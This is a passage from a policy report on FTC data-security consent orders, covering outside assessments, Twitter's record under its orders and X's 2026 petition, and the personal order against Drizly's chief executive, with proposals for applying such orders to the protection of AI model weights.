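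One clause in GoDaddy's order would be especially useful for protecting model weights. It requires GoDaddy to design its safeguards on the assumption that intruders are highly likely to get into its hosting service and that customers are at high risk of harm if they do. The company therefore can't justify a weak safeguard by arguing that an attack is improbable. An order requiring a developer to assume that a foreign intelligence agency wants its weights would prevent the developer from making the same argument.

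The incident-reporting clause would need rewriting for AI developers because it would not normally cover a theft of model weights alone. GoDaddy must report an incident to the FTC only if the law has already required it to tell a government body that someone may have obtained information about an individual consumer. Illuminate's clause has the same trigger, and state notification laws normally have the same gap.

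The yearly certification has a gap too. The GoDaddy executive must certify that the company has complied with the order and that every material violation the executive knows of has been either corrected or disclosed to the FTC. The second statement can be true even if GoDaddy found a serious violation, fixed it and told nobody.

If the government sues over a violation while either order is in force, that order's 20- or 10-year term normally restarts from the date of the complaint.

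### What changed in 2019

The FTC's older orders were much less specific. From the Microsoft Passport case in 2002 until 2018, the agency usually told companies to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and left most of the details to them. The Eleventh Circuit threw out LabMD's order in June 2018 and complained that it said "precious little" about how the laboratory should overhaul its security, according to Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018).

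The FTC rewrote its template the next year. Andrew Smith, who ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), citing seven orders from 2019, including those against Equifax and D-Link. The new orders named specific safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training. They required companies to present the security programme to their boards every year, and senior officers to certify compliance. They also demanded more of assessors, whom the FTC could now approve or reject every two years. Smith promised to make companies replace any assessor who did poor work.

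Under earlier orders, assessors mainly had to certify that a company's programme was working well enough. Under the new orders, they have to look for gaps and weaknesses, and the company may not mislead them, according to Fenwick's *FTC toughening stance on data security*.

Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, pointed out that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the security duties, a change Smith hadn't mentioned. Instead, the orders listed what a company must do "at a minimum", a phrase that also appears in the GoDaddy and Illuminate orders. Milch and Bieler doubted that this would satisfy the LabMD court. A company that does everything on the list still can't tell whether it has done enough. If the FTC later demanded another measure, it would probably have to argue that the measure was reasonable, and the two sides would again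 call rival experts.

The objection is right about safeguards that the order leaves out, but it is weak against those the order names. If GoDaddy stopped its daily network scans, a judge could find a violation without hearing an expert on what good security requires. The list of named safeguards therefore matters a great deal, and one for model weights would be harder to write because the FTC has no earlier cases to copy from. Courts may not settle the question soon, because they get few chances to review these orders. Milch and Bieler noted that companies had agreed to all but one of the FTC's cybersecurity orders since 2002.

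### How an assessment works

The company chooses and pays the assessor. It must send the assessor's name, affiliation and qualifications to an FTC official, who has sole discretion to refuse approval. The assessor must be independent, but one who hopes to be rehired in two years has a reason not to be too harsh. The FTC's power to refuse approval also gives the assessor a reason to be rigorous.

GoDaddy's order sets most of the scope of the outside assessment. The assessor must determine whether GoDaddy put the security programme into effect, how well each part worked over the whole assessment period, and whether the company fixed the weaknesses identified in the previous report. GoDaddy must give the assessor information about all of its networks and equipment, so that the company can't keep a neglected server out of the review by not mentioning it.

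The assessor also has to list the evidence behind the findings, including documents, interviews and tests, and explain why it was sufficient. No finding may rely primarily on what managers say. The report must also state how many hours each team member worked, which would help the FTC notice if, for example, two people spent only a week assessing a huge network.

The assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC by claiming that they are confidential or legally privileged. But GoDaddy doesn't have to show the assessor privileged documents. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer to commission the most candid report on a break-in themselves and keep it from the assessor.

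The FTC automatically receives only the first assessment. GoDaddy's covers the 12 months after the order and was due at the agency by about the end of August 2026. GoDaddy keeps the later ones and hands them over within ten days if the FTC asks. The order lasts 20 years, long enough for at least nine more assessments covering two years each, and the FTC could end up reading none of them. Illuminate's first assessment does not have to be complete until about the middle of 2027.

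The public sees even less of the outside assessments. By 2018 the FTC had generally published companies' own compliance reports in full but released the assessments only with heavy redactions. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018) described how researchers and advocacy groups had to file freedom of information requests to get even the redacted versions. Illuminate's order makes releasing later assessments somewhat easier, because the company must keep a redacted, publishable copy of each.

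### Audits and attestations

Many of these reviews were attestations, in which the company's managers describe their own controls and choose the criteria for judging them, and an outsider gives an opinion on whether the description is accurate. Officials and journalists have often called the reviews "audits", which suggests that the outsider checked the company against standards it didn't write.

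Suppose an AI developer states that only approved staff can copy its model's weights. An assessor doing an attestation might confirm that the company has an approval form and that everyone on the access list has filled one in. An auditor working from RAND's SL3 requirements would also ask whether the list is short enough, and might try to copy the weights using the account of an employee who isn't on it. If the list had 900 people on it, all with completed forms, the developer could pass the attestation but fail the audit.

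*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examines the assessments of Google and Facebook, which came under FTC privacy orders in 2011 and 2012. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, concluded from the redacted reports that the assessments were probably SOC 2 attestations. She quoted a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it. AI developers advertise SOC 2 reports to their business customers, so the same question of who chose the criteria applies to those reports.

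### What the assessors of Google and Facebook found

The published research on these assessments is critical of them. Hoofnagle (2016) found that the FTC's assessments were inadequate to ensure that companies kept their promises. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he based his article on a report about Google and another about TRENDnet, a camera maker, and argued that many in the policy world wrongly believed such assessments were as rigorous as formal audits.

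Gray found that Google's assessor had checked only seven points, including that Google had a written privacy programme, that some employees worked on it, and that Google adjusted it when the business changed. She considered the points so vague or repetitive that they meant almost nothing. The redacted 2012 report was 22 pages long for a company with 30,000 employees, and it applied the same standard to products as different as email and self-driving cars.

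The report also covered the period of the Safari cookie case, but the public version doesn't mention it. The redactions may hide a discussion of the case, so Gray couldn't be certain that the assessor had left it out. If the assessor did, the FTC received a favourable report on Google's privacy controls for a period when, by the FTC's own account, Google had misled users about privacy.

The best-known failure of an outside assessment involved Facebook. The accounting firm PwC did the first assessment under Facebook's 2012 order and found that the company's privacy programme met or exceeded the FTC's requirements, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. In 2014 a personality quiz app collected data that its developer passed to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and later estimated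 that it may have affected up to 87 million users. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

PwC had come across a related problem while assessing Facebook under the order. According to IAPP, The New York Times reported in 2018 that Facebook had failed to police how its partners handled users' data, and that PwC had noticed this but dismissed it. A more curious assessor might have asked how Facebook checked what happened to data after it left the company. But if the company sets the standard, and the standard requires only a policy for partners, the assessor can report that the company meets the standard because it has a policy.

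In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The new order required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying primarily on managers' statements, and gave the FTC power to approve or remove the assessor. The FTC wrote similar terms into its security orders that year.

These were privacy assessments, so they are limited evidence about security. Google and Facebook were accused of misusing data or sharing it too freely, while a security assessor mostly looks for ways an outsider could break in. A missing software update is easier to find than a misleading privacy setting. But an assessor who accepts managers' word that every server is up to date will miss any server that isn't, which is roughly how Equifax overlooked the flaw that let its intruders in.

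The FTC has occasionally acted against a poor assessment. In 2017 it alleged that Upromise, a rewards service for families saving for college, had violated an earlier order partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. Gray noted that the settlement required Upromise to get the FTC's approval for an assessment's scope and design as well as for the assessor. This addresses the main weakness of an attestation, which is that the company alone decides what the assessor examines.

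### LifeLock and the value of a certificate

LifeLock sold protection against identity theft, so it held Social Security numbers and other valuable data. A federal court order from 2010 required it to maintain a security programme. In 2015 the FTC alleged that LifeLock had failed to do so for about a year and a half, had made false advertising claims, and had broken the order's record-keeping rules. LifeLock agreed to pay $100 million without admitting the charges.

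During the disputed period, outside assessors certified that LifeLock met the card industry's security standard. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the settlement, arguing, according to Gray's summary, that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. The majority replied that such a certificate was relevant but did not by itself prove that the company's security was reasonable.

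Ohlhausen had a point about fairness. A company that hires a qualified assessor and passes has some reason to think it has complied, and it may question the value of the assessment if the FTC can disregard the result. The FTC had also just made yearly audits against the card standard central to its settlement with Wyndham, which supported her argument. But the standard is about card data, and LifeLock's order covered personal information much more broadly, so a certificate for the card systems couldn't show that the Social Security numbers were safe.

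The majority's position is the safer one to apply to AI developers. If a favourable assessment protected a company from enforcement, companies would look for the most lenient assessor the FTC would approve. An assessment that covered only customer databases could also shield a company from enforcement over weak protection of its model's weights.

### No study of whether orders prevent breaches

No published study appears to compare companies' breach rates before and after an FTC order, or with those of similar companies that had no order. The failures at Facebook, LifeLock and Twitter show that a company can be under an order for years and still have serious problems. They don't show how often that happens, because orders that worked tend to go unnoticed.

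Comparing breaches before and after an FTC order would be misleading, because the FTC mostly chooses companies that have just had a breach. If 1,000 similar companies each have a 5 percent chance of a breach in any year, about 50 will have one. If the FTC puts 20 of those 50 under order, about one of the 20 will have a breach the next year even if none of them changes anything. The drop from 20 breached companies to one would make the orders look very effective.

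Better detection can bias the comparison the other way. Suppose a company has ten break-ins in the decade before an order and detects three of them. Over the next decade, the order reduces break-ins to five and raises the detection rate from 30 to 60 percent. The company again detects three, so its record looks the same even though it had half as many break-ins.

A fairer study would compare companies under order with companies that the FTC investigated for similar failings but didn't charge. The FTC rarely names companies in the second group. It also often closes an investigation because the company's security was reasonable, so the two groups would differ from the start. The numbers are also small. If 47 companies each had a 5 percent yearly risk of a breach and orders halved it, the group would have about one breach a year instead of two, and it would take many years to distinguish that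 improvement from chance.

Smith supported the 2019 changes by citing Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013), which found that companies with an IT executive in top management were about 35 percent less likely to report a security breach. The finding is encouraging for orders that involve senior managers, but the companies in the study weren't under FTC orders. They had chosen to promote their IT executives, and companies that do so may already care more about security. The study also counted only reported breaches, so it left out any that a company missed.

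### The case for assessments

Assessments still help the FTC, which is too small to inspect dozens of companies itself, because they make each company pay for an outside review. James Kohm, then of the FTC's Enforcement Division, predicted in 2011 that a privacy review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even a mediocre review forces a company to write down its controls, and managers who know an outsider is coming may fix the worst problems beforehand.

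The FTC has sources of evidence besides the assessments. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, quoted by IAPP, argued in 2018 that the agency's enforcement work extended "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment". Under GoDaddy's order, the FTC can demand further sworn reports within ten days and interview any employee who agrees. An assessor's working papers could be more useful to investigators than the report, because they may record a problem that the assessor played down in the report.

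Most of the criticism also predates the 2019 changes. Gray objected in 2018 that assessors relied on managers' statements, and the FTC's orders now forbid assessors from relying primarily on them. Under the old system, Google could satisfy its assessor with seven general points. GoDaddy's assessor has to judge the effectiveness of a long list of named safeguards, many of them specific enough to test. Because the FTC wrote that list, the assessment is much closer to an audit against outside criteria.

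The changes are sensible, but nobody outside the FTC and the companies can easily tell whether the newer assessments are better in practice. The company still chooses and pays the assessor and keeps most of the reports. Gray proposed that the FTC hire and direct assessors at the company's expense. She acknowledged that a federal law on how agencies handle money might complicate this, but argued that the law didn't rule it out. She also wanted the FTC to publish more of each report, partly because an assessor who relied too heavily on managers' word would then risk public embarrassment. Having the government hire the assessors would work well for AI developers, but publishing more of each report would be dangerous for them if the published parts helped a spy.

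### Testing weight security against a state attacker

An order modelled on GoDaddy's would first have to change what the assessor examines. GoDaddy's programme protects its hosting service and consumers' information, and Illuminate's protects only personal information. An AI developer's order would have to name the model weights, including backups and copies on researchers' machines or at outside data centres. The developer would have to make a complete inventory before the assessment, because the assessor couldn't judge the protection of copies the developer had forgotten.

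The assessor would also need criteria. GoDaddy's order requires its assessor to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", but the security profession has no accepted procedure for deciding whether a company can resist a foreign intelligence agency. RAND's security levels could provide some of these criteria. An assessor could check whether a developer has the four independent layers of defence that SL4 requires, but would still have to find out whether those layers would stop an attack.

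To test whether a developer's defenses would stop a state attacker, the assessor would have to attack them. GoDaddy's yearly simulated attack is a good model in principle, but it is too small. A $500,000 review has only a twentieth of the largest budget RAND gave for an SL4 attack. The developer could stretch that budget by giving the testers an ordinary employee's account on the first day. They could then skip the months a real spy might spend getting inside and test whether someone inside can reach the model weights and get them out. The assessor would need permission to test the live systems, the buildings and the staff, because a state attacker would not stay within the part of the network the company had set aside for the exercise.

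Simulated thefts would also show how well the developer's monitoring works, but only if there were enough of them. Staff who catch all ten simulated thefts could still have a true detection rate of only 74 percent, because a team with that rate would catch ten in a row about one time in twenty (0.74^10 is about 0.05). Staff would have to catch 59 in a row to rule out a true rate below 95 percent with the same confidence. Even that result would apply only to thefts like the simulated ones, and a foreign agency may have methods that no tester knows.

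American intelligence agencies may know which methods foreign spies are using against AI developers, which would help an assessor, but one without a security clearance couldn't see most of that information. The government would have to clear some assessors or supply its own testers. Otherwise, an assessor could reasonably report on security against ordinary criminals and skilled professionals but would be guessing about the best-resourced states.

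The finished report would be a target for spies because it would list the developer's weaknesses. GoDaddy and Illuminate have to send their first assessments to the FTC by email or overnight courier, and their assessors must be able to produce the supporting documents for five years. Those terms are adequate for a web host, but a list of ways to steal a frontier model would need nearly as much protection as the model's weights, perhaps with FTC staff reading it on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility.

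Assessments every two years would also leave long gaps in a business that moves this fast. The acquisitions clause in GoDaddy's order sets a better trigger for testing. Before GoDaddy connects a newly bought company's systems to its network, it must have their safeguards independently tested and fix any material risks. An AI developer's order could apply the same rule to every new data centre, so that the developer could not move model weights there until testers had tried to steal a dummy file of the same size.

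## Twitter under an FTC security order since 2011

Twitter has been under an FTC security order since March 2011, and its experience is among the best documented of any company under such an order. The order continued to bind the company after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Twitter's record shows how the FTC, the assessors and the company's own staff acted when something went wrong.

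### The 2009 takeovers

In 2009 Twitter told users in its privacy policy that it used "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" to protect their information from unauthorised access. Users could click a button labelled "Protect my tweets" so that only followers they approved could read their tweets.

Hackers gained administrative control of Twitter twice in 2009. In January, according to the FTC, a hacker used an automated tool to submit thousands of guesses to Twitter's login page and found an administrative password, which was a common dictionary word in lowercase letters. The hacker reset several users' passwords and posted some of the new ones online. Other intruders used these to send fake tweets, including one from Barack Obama's account that offered free petrol. In April a second hacker broke into an employee's personal email account, found two passwords there and used them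 to guess the employee's similar administrative password.

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Twitter, Inc.* (2011) charged the company with misrepresenting its security and failing to honour users' privacy choices. For about three years, Twitter had given nearly all its employees administrative control, which let them reset users' passwords, read private tweets and send tweets in users' names. The FTC said Twitter also lacked adequate rules against using dictionary words as administrative passwords or reusing passwords from other services.

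The commissioners approved the final settlement by five votes to none. It barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how it protected their nonpublic information. Twitter also had to set up a security programme and have an independent auditor assess it every other year for ten years, according to the FTC. Twitter paid no fine. Like the agency's other orders of that period, the settlement let Twitter choose most of the safeguards.

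### The takeover of July 2020

On July 15, 2020, hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other famous people to promise to double any bitcoin that followers sent. They had compromised 130 accounts, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Is NYDFS Targeting Social Media for Its Next Round of Cyber Regulations?* (2020). They stole more than $118,000 worth of bitcoin.

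New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because some of the accounts belonged to cryptocurrency companies it regulated. According to Orrick's summary, it found that the hackers had phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and obtained login details from four of them. Twitter's staff also needed a second proof of identity to log in. The hackers got around this by sending employees to a fake login page and copying what they typed into the real one. Some employees then approved the login request that appeared on their phones.

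The regulator concluded that Twitter's access controls and security monitoring were inadequate. The company had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* reported that Twitter was also criticized for not tightening its security when staff began working from home. Two former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 people had access to the internal tools the hackers used.

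A 17-year-old in Florida led the scheme and later pleaded guilty. On RAND's scale, an attack like this belongs at SL1 or SL2, far below the levels for state attacks. Twitter had been under the order for nine years when the attack happened, and an outsider should have assessed its security programme at least four times. The full assessments aren't public, so it is unclear whether any of them warned about the number of staff with access to these tools. The assessors may have missed the problem, or Twitter may have ignored their warnings. Some of the weaknesses, such as the lack of a security chief, arose late in the order's first decade.

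Better passwords would have stopped the January 2009 attack but not the July 2020 attack, because employees gave their passwords away. Giving fewer people access to the most powerful tools would have reduced the risk both times.

### What the $150 million penalty punished

The FTC did not charge Twitter over the 2020 takeover. The company's $150 million penalty, which the FTC announced in May 2022, was for misleading users about how it used their contact details.

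From at least May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address for account security purposes, such as recovering a lost password. More than 140 million users supplied one, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022). Twitter also used these details to sell advertising. Advertisers uploaded lists of phone numbers and email addresses, and Twitter matched the lists against its own records and showed ads to the users it found, without giving those users' details to the advertisers.

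Twitter disclosed this in October 2019 and said it had been unintentional. The Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Twitter had violated the 2011 order's ban on misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy and had falsely claimed to follow the Privacy Shield principles. None of the charges required proof that Twitter's defences were weak or that a hacker had obtained anyone's phone number.

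The penalty came to about $1.07 for each of the 140 million users and about 3 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.1 billion. That is small for a practice that lasted more than six years. Still, the FTC could seek a penalty only because Twitter was already under an order.

It is disputed whether Twitter misled anyone. Its privacy policy said that it used phone numbers and email addresses for advertising (Alston & Bird, 2022). The FTC replied that broad statements buried in a long document don't override a specific statement made to users as they hand over their information.

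In January 2026 a California appeals court ruled for the company in a private suit over the same conduct, finding that the privacy policy had clearly disclosed the advertising use. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which asks the FTC to end the current order, treats that ruling as proof that the agency's case was baseless. The ruling is useful evidence for X, but it doesn't prove the FTC's case baseless, because the FTC was not a party and the court was not applying Section 5. Someone who types a phone number into a security form also has little reason to read the privacy policy. The California Supreme Court has since agreed to review the case, although X says the review concerns only who is entitled to sue.

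### The 2022 order

The settlement also replaced the 2011 order with a much more detailed one, which runs until at least 2042:

| | 2011 order | 2022 order |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Security | Security and privacy |
| Staff access | Mostly left to Twitter | Controls on databases of user information and on tools that can reach users' accounts |
| Network tests | Regular, with no set interval | Scans every four months and simulated attacks every year, with both repeated after an intrusion |
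| New products | No special review | A risk assessment before launch, and a written privacy review if the risk is material |
| Outside assessment | Every two years for 10 years | After the first year, then every two years for 20 years |
| Incident report to the FTC | None | Within 30 days, if the incident affects at least 250 users |

Twitter must also let people use multi-factor authentication without giving a phone number. It can't target advertisements using the phone numbers and email addresses it collected for security before the order.

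The incident clause is broader than the one in GoDaddy's order because it covers exposed personal information even when no other law requires the company to notify a government body. But its 250-user threshold could exclude an attack like the one in July 2020, which compromised 130 accounts. A user-count threshold would be even less suitable for model weights, because the theft of a single file could be a developer's worst incident.

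### Peiter Zatko's allegations

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had worked at Google and the Defense Department, to improve its security after the 2020 takeover. It fired him in January 2022. In July he sent a complaint to the FTC, the Justice Department and the SEC, and it became public in August, three months after the penalty. He alleged that:

- about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and user data, and the company kept little track of what they did there;
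- about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software;
- the Indian government had forced it to employ at least one government agent, who could have reached user data;
- it had never complied with the 2011 order and had misled regulators about whether it deleted the data of people who closed their accounts.

Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called this a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said the company had fired Zatko for poor performance and leadership. Twitter said it controlled access to data through background checks and monitoring and that foreign governments did not influence its hiring.

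Zatko told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022 that the FBI had warned Twitter about at least one Chinese intelligence agent on its payroll. He also said that the FTC was outmatched by the largest technology companies and let them "grade their own homework". In his account, Twitter's executives feared France's privacy regulator more than the FTC, and a one-time fine of $150 million would not have worried them much. He had a reason to resent the company, but he had also seen firsthand how it treated its regulators.

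A criminal case lends some support to Zatko's warning about foreign agents. In August 2022 a federal jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that another employee, Ali Alzabarah, had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis in 2015, when Twitter was under the 2011 order. Alzabarah left the United States before prosecutors charged him and has not stood trial. The New York Times reported that Twitter first learned of the plot from Western intelligence officials. The case does not prove Zatko's claims about Indian and Chinese agents, whom no prosecutor has publicly charged.

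His claim about staff access also received some support in January 2023, when The Washington Post reported that a second former employee had told the FTC that engineers could still switch on an internal program, once called "GodMode", and tweet from any account. But this is also an insider's allegation, and the FTC has never publicly found that Twitter violated the security requirements of either order.

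### The FTC and Musk's Twitter

Musk cited Zatko's allegations in court as a reason to abandon his purchase of Twitter, but he completed it on October 27, 2022. Within two weeks, the company's heads of security, privacy and compliance had all resigned.

The FTC responded by questioning the company more often. It sent 16 demand letters between the takeover and July 2023, compared with about 28 in the previous decade or so, according to a court filing by X that Fortune (2023) described. The pace rose from about one letter every five months to about one every 16 days. A letter could contain dozens of questions, and X said it had answered more than 200 questions by the middle of 2023.

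In March 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the FTC of harassing Twitter for political reasons. Their best example was a December 13, 2022, letter in which the agency told Twitter to identify every journalist it had given access to internal files. Musk had invited several writers to examine how the company's previous managers had moderated posts, a project known as the Twitter Files.

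The FTC had good reason to ask what those writers could see, because internal systems might have exposed users' private messages. It had much less need for a list of journalists. If it had asked about every outsider with access, whatever their profession, it would have learned the same thing about security without appearing to investigate the press.

X also accused the FTC of pressuring X's assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young. David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work had begun. The agency had given the firm a list of procedures it wanted performed, and he said it also conveyed that it expected the firm to find deficiencies. Ernst & Young resigned in early 2023 without completing an assessment.

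The list of procedures is easy to defend because some earlier assessors had tested so little. Telling an assessor what the tests should find is harder to defend, because it would make a critical report no more reliable than a lenient one written to please the company. Roque's testimony describes how he understood the conversations, and the FTC had reason to expect problems. He also testified that Twitter had lost "the entire internal audit team" and its compliance functions.

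In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end or modify the order and stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The Justice Department opposed the motion and cited former employees' testimony that Musk's Twitter had launched a new version of its paid subscription service too quickly for the usual security and privacy review. The court denied the motion in November.

In February 2024, the FTC told Congress that during the Twitter Files episode, Musk had told staff to give one outsider "full access to everything at Twitter". The company issued that person a laptop and an internal account, and planned to grant more access than an ordinary employee had. Long-serving members of the security team worried that this would violate the order and intervened. In the end, employees operated the systems on the outsiders' behalf. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, cites this episode to dispute X's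 claim that it has never come close to a violation.

### Prevention, detection and punishment

The public record contains no example of an outside assessor discovering a serious problem at Twitter:

| Problem | How it came to light | What the FTC did |
|---|---|---|
| Employees working for Saudi Arabia, 2014–2015 | Intelligence officials warned Twitter | No charge |
| Security contact details used for advertising, 2013–2019 | Twitter disclosed it | $150 million penalty and a new order |
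| Account takeover, July 2020 | The hackers tweeted a scam | No charge |
| Poor security alleged by Zatko, 2022 | He reported it | Investigated, no charge |
| Plan to give an outsider full access, December 2022 | The outsiders published what they found | Investigated, no charge |

Assessors may have found other problems that Twitter fixed quietly. They had no particular duty to look for the misuse of phone numbers, because the 2011 order required them to assess the security programme, which did not cover advertising. But they were supposed to assess access controls, and the Saudi case and the 2020 takeover both involved staff accounts with broad powers.

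The order failed to prevent either incident, and nobody can know how many others it prevented. The events of December 2022 are the best evidence that it stopped something. Without the order, the security team could still have objected to Musk's plan, but he was the company's only director and was dismissing much of its staff. The order let them object on the ground that the company risked a penalty.

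An FTC order against an AI developer could help its employees in the same way. An engineer told to copy model weights onto a contractor's machine could refuse more safely if the order prohibited it. An explicit ban would help most, because the engineer wouldn't have to argue with an executive about what "reasonable" security meant.

The FTC's success in punishing Twitter also depended on a specific duty, because the agency could compare what users read when they entered a phone number with what Twitter did with the number. To penalise the company for the 2020 takeover, it would have had to show that the security programme fell short of a general standard of reasonableness. The FTC's order against LabMD had failed two years earlier because it relied on such a standard. The agency has not explained why it did not penalise Twitter for the takeover, but this difficulty was probably part of the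 reason. The 2022 order should make a similar case easier, since it specifically requires controls on tools that can reach users' accounts.

### X's petition to end the order

The order remained in force through 2025. According to X Corp., the consulting firm FTI, which replaced Ernst & Young, assessed the company's programme for the two years to May 2025, found no material violation and concluded that the security strategy was "reasonably designed" to protect against threats. In its public filing, X quotes only a few lines of the assessment and asks the FTC to keep the rest confidential, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the assessment was.

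On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel the order or let it expire by the end of the year. It argued that new owners and managers had transformed the company, that other privacy laws already required most of the same protections, and that a future Commission could use the order to punish speech it disliked. It also argued that the order held back American AI by diverting engineers who could be working on AI. X belongs to the same group of companies as xAI, which makes the Grok models.

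The company's own figures undermine the last argument. Since 2022 it has spent about $15.6 million on lawyers and auditors because of the order, along with about 13,000 hours of staff time, which is equivalent to fewer than two full-time employees over four years. The order is expensive, but most of the money went to outside firms, and engineers who build AI models could have lost only a little time to it. The order also does not require xAI to protect Grok's weights, because it covers only information about individual consumers.

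A 1995 FTC decision supports the argument about new owners. The agency set aside an order against National Comics after the publisher had become DC Comics under different ownership. But Twitter's order expressly binds its successors. Senators opposing the petition argued that any company could otherwise escape an order by merging or changing its name (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Colleagues Demand FTC Reject X’s Petition to Evade Privacy Obligations*). Musk also knew that the company was under FTC supervision when he agreed to buy it, a point the senators made in their letter (Senator Markey's office (2026)).

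The FTC (2026) invited public comments on X's petition until July 2. EPIC and other privacy groups asked it to keep the whole order, while 12 states led by Iowa supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Swift's *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (2026) predicted that a win for X would lead other large technology companies to ask for release from their own orders.

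It is unclear whether the Commission has since voted. It had only two members in the summer of 2026 and cannot act on a tie, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy*. If the two members disagreed about the petition, the order would stay in force, and X would owe another outside assessment covering the two years to May 2027.

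## Holding executives personally responsible: Drizly and Uber

Twitter's order has bound the company under two sets of owners, but it doesn't bind former managers in their next jobs. The FTC can also write an order against an individual, and some of the duties then go with that person to other companies. It did so with James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, in a settlement announced in October 2022. Earlier that month, a jury had convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of hiding a breach from the FTC.

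### When the FTC can name an individual

To get an order about someone's future conduct, the FTC has to show only that the person took part directly in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it. A federal appeals court adopted this test in *FTC v. Ross* (2014), and at least five others use it, according to *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (Wilson, 2022). Authority over the company's practices in general is enough, so a chief executive could be liable for a badly protected server they had never heard of.

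To get money from an executive, the FTC must also show that the executive knew the conduct was deceptive, was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, or strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. A chief executive who reads a report that the company's backups are unencrypted, but leaves a claim on the website that they are encrypted, knows the claim is deceptive. If the executive then tells staff to stop writing such reports, ignorance of the next problem probably won't be a defense. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 *AMG* decision, the FTC would also have to seek the money through Section 19, which is slower.

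The test for an order against an individual is so broad that whether the FTC names an executive usually depends on its own restraint. The agency has traditionally considered whether an order against the company alone would work, and how much the individual knew and did. It often names the owner of a small fraudulent business, who could otherwise close one company and open another.

The FTC had named an executive in a security case before Drizly. In 2019 it charged the software company InfoTrax and Mark Rawlins, who had studied computer science, approved the company's security policies and regularly discussed data security with clients. Rellas had much less to do with security, which became the main dispute in his case.

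### How Drizly lost its customers' data

Drizly had more than 360 employees and ran a website and apps that local shops used to sell alcohol for delivery. Its databases covered more than 2.5 million people and held home addresses, order histories and details bought from other firms, such as income and marital status. Rellas, a co-founder, became chief executive in August 2018.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Drizly had a clear warning in 2018. An employee posted the login details for Drizly's Amazon cloud account on a public page of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Strangers used the details to mine cryptocurrency on Drizly's servers until the company noticed and changed them.

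The later breach also began with GitHub. In April 2018 Drizly gave an executive access to its private code for a one-day programming event. He never used the access again, but Drizly didn't remove it. His GitHub password had seven characters, he used it for other accounts, and he had not turned on multi-factor authentication. In July 2020 an intruder got into his account with login details from an unrelated breach. The intruder found the keys to Drizly's cloud account in the code, changed the account's security settings and copied the customer table. Drizly learned of the theft from reports that its customers' accounts were for sale on criminal forums.

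The FTC alleged that any of three cheap measures would probably have stopped the intruder: regular reviews of who had access, multi-factor authentication for everyone with access to the code, or a scan for stored keys. It charged Drizly and Rellas with unfair security practices. It also charged them with deception, because the privacy policy had promised "standard" security practices.

The FTC's case against Rellas himself rested on his failure to hire a senior executive for security, although he had hired them for finance, law, marketing, retail, human resources, product and analytics. In the FTC's view, he had neither put reasonable security in place nor properly delegated the task. This theory is easy to prove, because an organisation chart shows the missing post and the FTC doesn't have to establish what he knew about GitHub. It also blames him for some decisions he may not have made.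 The executive received his GitHub access four months before Rellas took charge, although it stayed open for almost two years under Rellas.

### The terms that follow Rellas

The final order, which the FTC issued on January 9, 2023, applies to Rellas for ten years at any other business that holds personal information from 25,000 or more consumers. It covers him if he is the majority owner, the chief executive, or another senior officer with direct or indirect responsibility for information security. He then has 180 days to make sure that the business has a security programme. These duties are lighter than Drizly's own:

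| | Drizly | A later company that Rellas runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the programme | 60 days | 180 days |
| Duration | 20 years | Until January 2033 |
| Named safeguards | Many, including phishing-resistant logins and a ban on storing unsecured keys | None; the safeguards must match the risks the company identifies |
| Network tests | Scans every four months, a simulated attack every year | The same |
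| Outside assessment | After the first 180 days, then every two years | None |
| Incident reports to the FTC | Within 10 days of notifying another government body | None |

Rellas must also tell the FTC within 14 days when he changes jobs, and the agency can demand sworn reports from him. Neither he nor Drizly paid anything under the order.

It is easy to check whether Rellas's next company has a written programme, an employee in charge of it and a yearly simulated attack. But if the company had all of these and still left out multi-factor authentication, the FTC would have to argue that the company's safeguards didn't match its risks. A court might find the duty to match them as hard to enforce as the one in the LabMD order.

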